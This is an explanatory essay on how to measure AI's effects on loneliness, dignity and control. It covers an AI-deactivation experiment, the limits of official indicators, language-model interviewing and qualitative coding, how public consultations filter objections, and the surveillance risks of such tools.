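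People may not know what helps them, either. About six in ten said they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, and those who did found it about as helpful as others found seeing a friend. Yet Gault reports that young people with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, while the quality of online-only friendships made no comparable difference. Scrolling might relieve loneliness temporarily without making people feel lonely less often. If so, asking people only what helps would make scrolling and seeing a friend look equally good.

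A single survey also cannot show a trend. A figure of 93% could be an improvement from 88% ten years earlier or a decline from 98%.

### What happened when people stopped using AI

An experiment can show whether a correlation is causal. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

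Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others by about 0.1 standard deviations, a small change that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. They also met more people in person, felt better supported, and spent no less time working. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still less lonely.

About 84% of these people used AI most often for productivity, and only 3% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. A survey about AI companions would have missed nearly all of this use. The effect may come from AI making small exchanges unnecessary, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas.

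The general measures of well-being, by contrast, showed no significant change. If Zhao and colleagues had asked only about mood and overall well-being, they would have had no evidence of any effect. Feelings of competence and autonomy did not differ between the groups at the end of the two weeks, but two weeks later they were higher among those who had stopped for longer. That result is more tentative because fewer people answered the later survey.

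The experiment has other weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and some may have made a special effort to see people. All participants were willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, so people who depend heavily on it are probably under-represented. In the two-week group 86% finished the main surveys, compared with 74% of the one-day group, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. The results were similar after the researchers adjusted for this.

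### How far quiet indicators should reassure

A country's indicators may show no loss either because there is none or because they can't detect it.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 countries that all use AI heavily, friendship is eroding in 200, so the chance of erosion in any one country is 20% before anyone looks at the statistics. The indicators falsely show a problem in 10% of the 800 countries without erosion and correctly show none in the other 720. The chance that friendship is eroding in a country where the indicators show no problem depends on how many of the 200 cases of erosion they detect.

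| Share of real erosion that the indicators catch | Troubled countries with no alarm | Healthy countries with no alarm | Chance of erosion when there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 720 | 20% |
| 30% | 140 | 720 | 16% |
| 60% | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| 90% | 20 | 720 | 3% |

If the chance of erosion is 20% and the indicators detect 30% of real cases, a year without an alarm lowers that chance only to 16%, which should hardly change anyone's mind. If they detect 90%, it falls to about 3%. Indicators that detect only 10% are no help, because they also raise an alarm 10% of the time when nothing is wrong.

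An alarm from the weak indicators is more informative than the absence of one. If they caught 30% of cases, they would raise 60 true alarms and 80 false ones, so a country with an alarm would have about a 43% chance of erosion. A government with poor indicators therefore has good reason to investigate a bad figure, though a good figure should not reassure it much.

The starting estimate also matters. Someone who began by thinking erosion as likely as not would still put the chance at 44% after a quiet year with the weak indicators, and at 10% with the strong ones. Strong indicators would bring this person's estimate much closer to that of someone who began less worried, while weak ones would leave most of the gap between them.

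More indicators can help. If five indicators each detected 30% of erosion and none showed any, the chance of erosion would fall from 20% to about 7%, assuming their failures are unrelated. But if all five depended on the same survey, and it did not reach people who had withdrawn from social life, all five might provide little more evidence than one.

The results of Zhao and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often a survey would detect a realistic change. Suppose AI made everyone in a country lonelier by the amount they measured, and a statistical office asks 1,000 people each year whether they felt lonely for much of the previous day. If 20% used to say yes and loneliness follows a bell curve, about 23% would now say yes. An office that accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm would detect this rise about 60% of the time. If it surveyed 5,000 people, it would almost always detect the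 rise.

A larger sample is thus a cheap remedy only when the survey already includes the right question. If the office asked only about general well-being, and AI affected that as little as it seemed to in the experiment, interviewing 5,000 people would mainly make the well-being figure more precise, without measuring any good the survey left out.

Nobody knows how often official indicators detect losses of friendship, dignity or control. Researchers could estimate this by listing losses known from other sources and checking how many the indicators had recorded in time. The estimate would probably be too high, because the list would omit losses that no one had discovered.

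### Using language models to record what numbers drop

*Meaning Is Not A Metric* proposes that language models could read the life stories that surveys leave out. It borrows the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's distinction between thin description, which records what people did, and thick description, which explains what it meant to them.

In the Kula ring of the Trobriand Islands, near New Guinea, islanders crossed dangerous seas in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A trade statistician would have recorded people taking great risks for goods of no obvious use. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski found that the objects brought their holders honour and standing, much as a sports trophy does. He had to live among the islanders to learn this. Thick description, which explains what actions mean to the people involved, has never worked on the scale of a census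 because it requires this kind of fieldwork.

The proposal is most concrete about qualitative coding, a method social scientists use to turn text into data. A researcher reads some of the material, writes a careful definition of a theme and a scale, such as 0 (absent) to 3 (strongly present), and trains assistants to score the rest. Each study needs its own definitions. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* suggests that a language model could write these definitions as well as apply them, while human coders score some of the same texts as a check.

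A health department might use this method on interviews with 10,000 care home residents. The model could identify staff talking over residents' heads as a common complaint and count how often it comes up in each home. The department would then have a partial measure of dignity that no official had thought of in advance. This is an advantage over a questionnaire, but the model would still miss residents who didn't mention the problem because they had stopped expecting respect.

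The proposal's score from 0 to 3 is itself a metric, which is in some tension with its argument that every metric eventually fails as a proxy. If homes' funding depended on the score, managers might train staff to avoid the phrases that the model counts. But the method also provides the text behind the score, so a researcher who suspects that homes are gaming it can go back to the interviews and look for something else.

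It also lists difficulties other than accuracy. A thumbs-up is friendly in some places and insulting in others, so a system that assigns it one meaning will misread some people. Experts and the people they study may describe the same life differently, and both descriptions may be needed. Knowing what something means to a person also doesn't show how much it matters to them. An interviewer can change the answers too, because people rate the same event as more or less meaningful depending on the story they fit it into. If one AI model interviewed millions of people, it might lead them towards similar stories.

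*Meaning Is Not A Metric* sets out a position and reports no trial, but researchers have begun to test parts of the idea. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to sort what participants wrote after two weeks without AI. About 42% described better social interactions, another 42% described little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed ones. Nearly 8% said they had turned to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, which is a plausible explanation for the loneliness result. The researchers' formal analysis, which they treat as exploratory, also linked lower loneliness to more and better time with others.

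Other trials have let a model conduct the interview. In 2024 the economists Friedrich Geiecke and Xavier Jaravel released a free platform on which a language model interviews people by text and asks follow-up questions. One of their test topics was what gives people a sense of meaning in life. Specialists who graded the transcripts rated the AI's interviews about as good as an average human expert's. In December 2025 Anthropic reported on 1,250 interviews that Claude had held with professionals about their work, which would have taken one person more than 300 working days at four interviews a day.

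Anthropic's trial also shows a limit of interviews. About 65% of the professionals said that AI mainly helped them with tasks, and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. In Anthropic's records of how people used Claude, the split was almost even. The records covered different people, and some users may rework Claude's answers after the conversation ends, but people may also prefer to describe themselves as in charge. Even with careful questions, an interviewer can't rely on people's own accounts to find out whether they are losing skills or control.

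### Whether a better record would change decisions

An organisation can keep an excellent record of what people say and still ignore it. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* uses the term "legibility trap" for the way official records filter out the most challenging objections. It bases its argument on 22 public documents about three American cases.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials use a model to score the risk to a child when someone reports possible maltreatment. The county said that community engagement was a priority and that it had held six meetings about the project. The participants named in an evaluation were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. The documents do not show that any of the families whose data the model used took part. In separate research, families objected to treating poverty as a sign that a child is at risk. The official documents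 never mention this objection, and the county's ethics review mainly discussed the model's predictive accuracy.

In 2020, Detroit's city council heard objections to the police's use of facial recognition. The activist Tawana Petty said the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councillor explained his vote by saying crime victims wanted every available tool. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* argues that this reply treated a challenge to the whole practice as just one preference among several.

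Better recording would have helped more in Allegheny County than in Detroit. If the county had interviewed the families, even using AI, their objection would probably have come up. In Detroit the objection was already on the public record, and the councillor may have understood it and disagreed. A more sensitive summary of Petty's speech would not have given her the power to stop the contract.

The paper does not discuss interviews by language models, so its argument applies to them only by extension. According to the paper, the trap arises when an agency is accountable only for what it has documented, fixes its categories beforehand, and receives objections that do not fit them. A model that creates categories after reading people's answers would relax the second condition. But the agency would still choose the question. If it asked residents how the police should use facial recognition,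 they would say less about whether the police should use it at all.

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* identifies a partial solution in Oakland, California. Before approving surveillance technology, the city council there must consider the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and conclude that the benefits outweigh the costs. The paper credits the solution to a legal power to refuse, a reviewer independent of the police, a burden of proof on the city and a yearly review. Even so, a lawsuit accused the city of withholding documents from the commission, whose nine volunteers had no full-time staff. A language model could help such volunteers read thousands of pages of police records, but only if the police provided them.

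Two researchers chose these cases because they differ and interpreted the documents themselves, so the paper shows how the filtering can happen but not how often it does. They say they would be wrong if even one well-designed consultation had given a community real authority over a public AI system without outside legal power. They found no such case in the research they reviewed.

### Surveillance

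A government that can use a language model to read 10,000 interviews for signs of neglect can also use one to read everyone's messages for signs of disloyalty. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* raises this objection itself, citing the "thoughtcrime" of George Orwell's *1984*, which the state needed legions of spies and informers to detect. The labor that surveillance required used to give people some protection. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a population of about 16 million, and still could not read everything. Language models remove much of the need for that labor.

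The paper responds to a related worry, that powerful institutions would misuse or ignore such tools, by arguing that good policies will need the technology to exist first. That is true but not very reassuring, because the same technology could serve bad policies. A government that wanted to watch its critics also would not need to wait for researchers to solve the problem of interpreting culture, since a crude search for dissent would be enough.

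Ordinary survey answers expose people much less than interviews do. A score of 4 out of 10 for satisfaction at work reveals little about who gave it, whereas a description of a quarrel with a particular manager may identify the writer even without a name. People who fear being identified will leave out what matters most or refuse to take part. The interviews would then be least informative where people had most reason to complain.

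A statistical office can reduce the danger by interviewing a random sample of a few thousand volunteers and leaving everyone else's messages alone. It could also delete the transcripts once the model has scored them, but then nobody could search them ten years later for a loss that the first set of themes did not cover.
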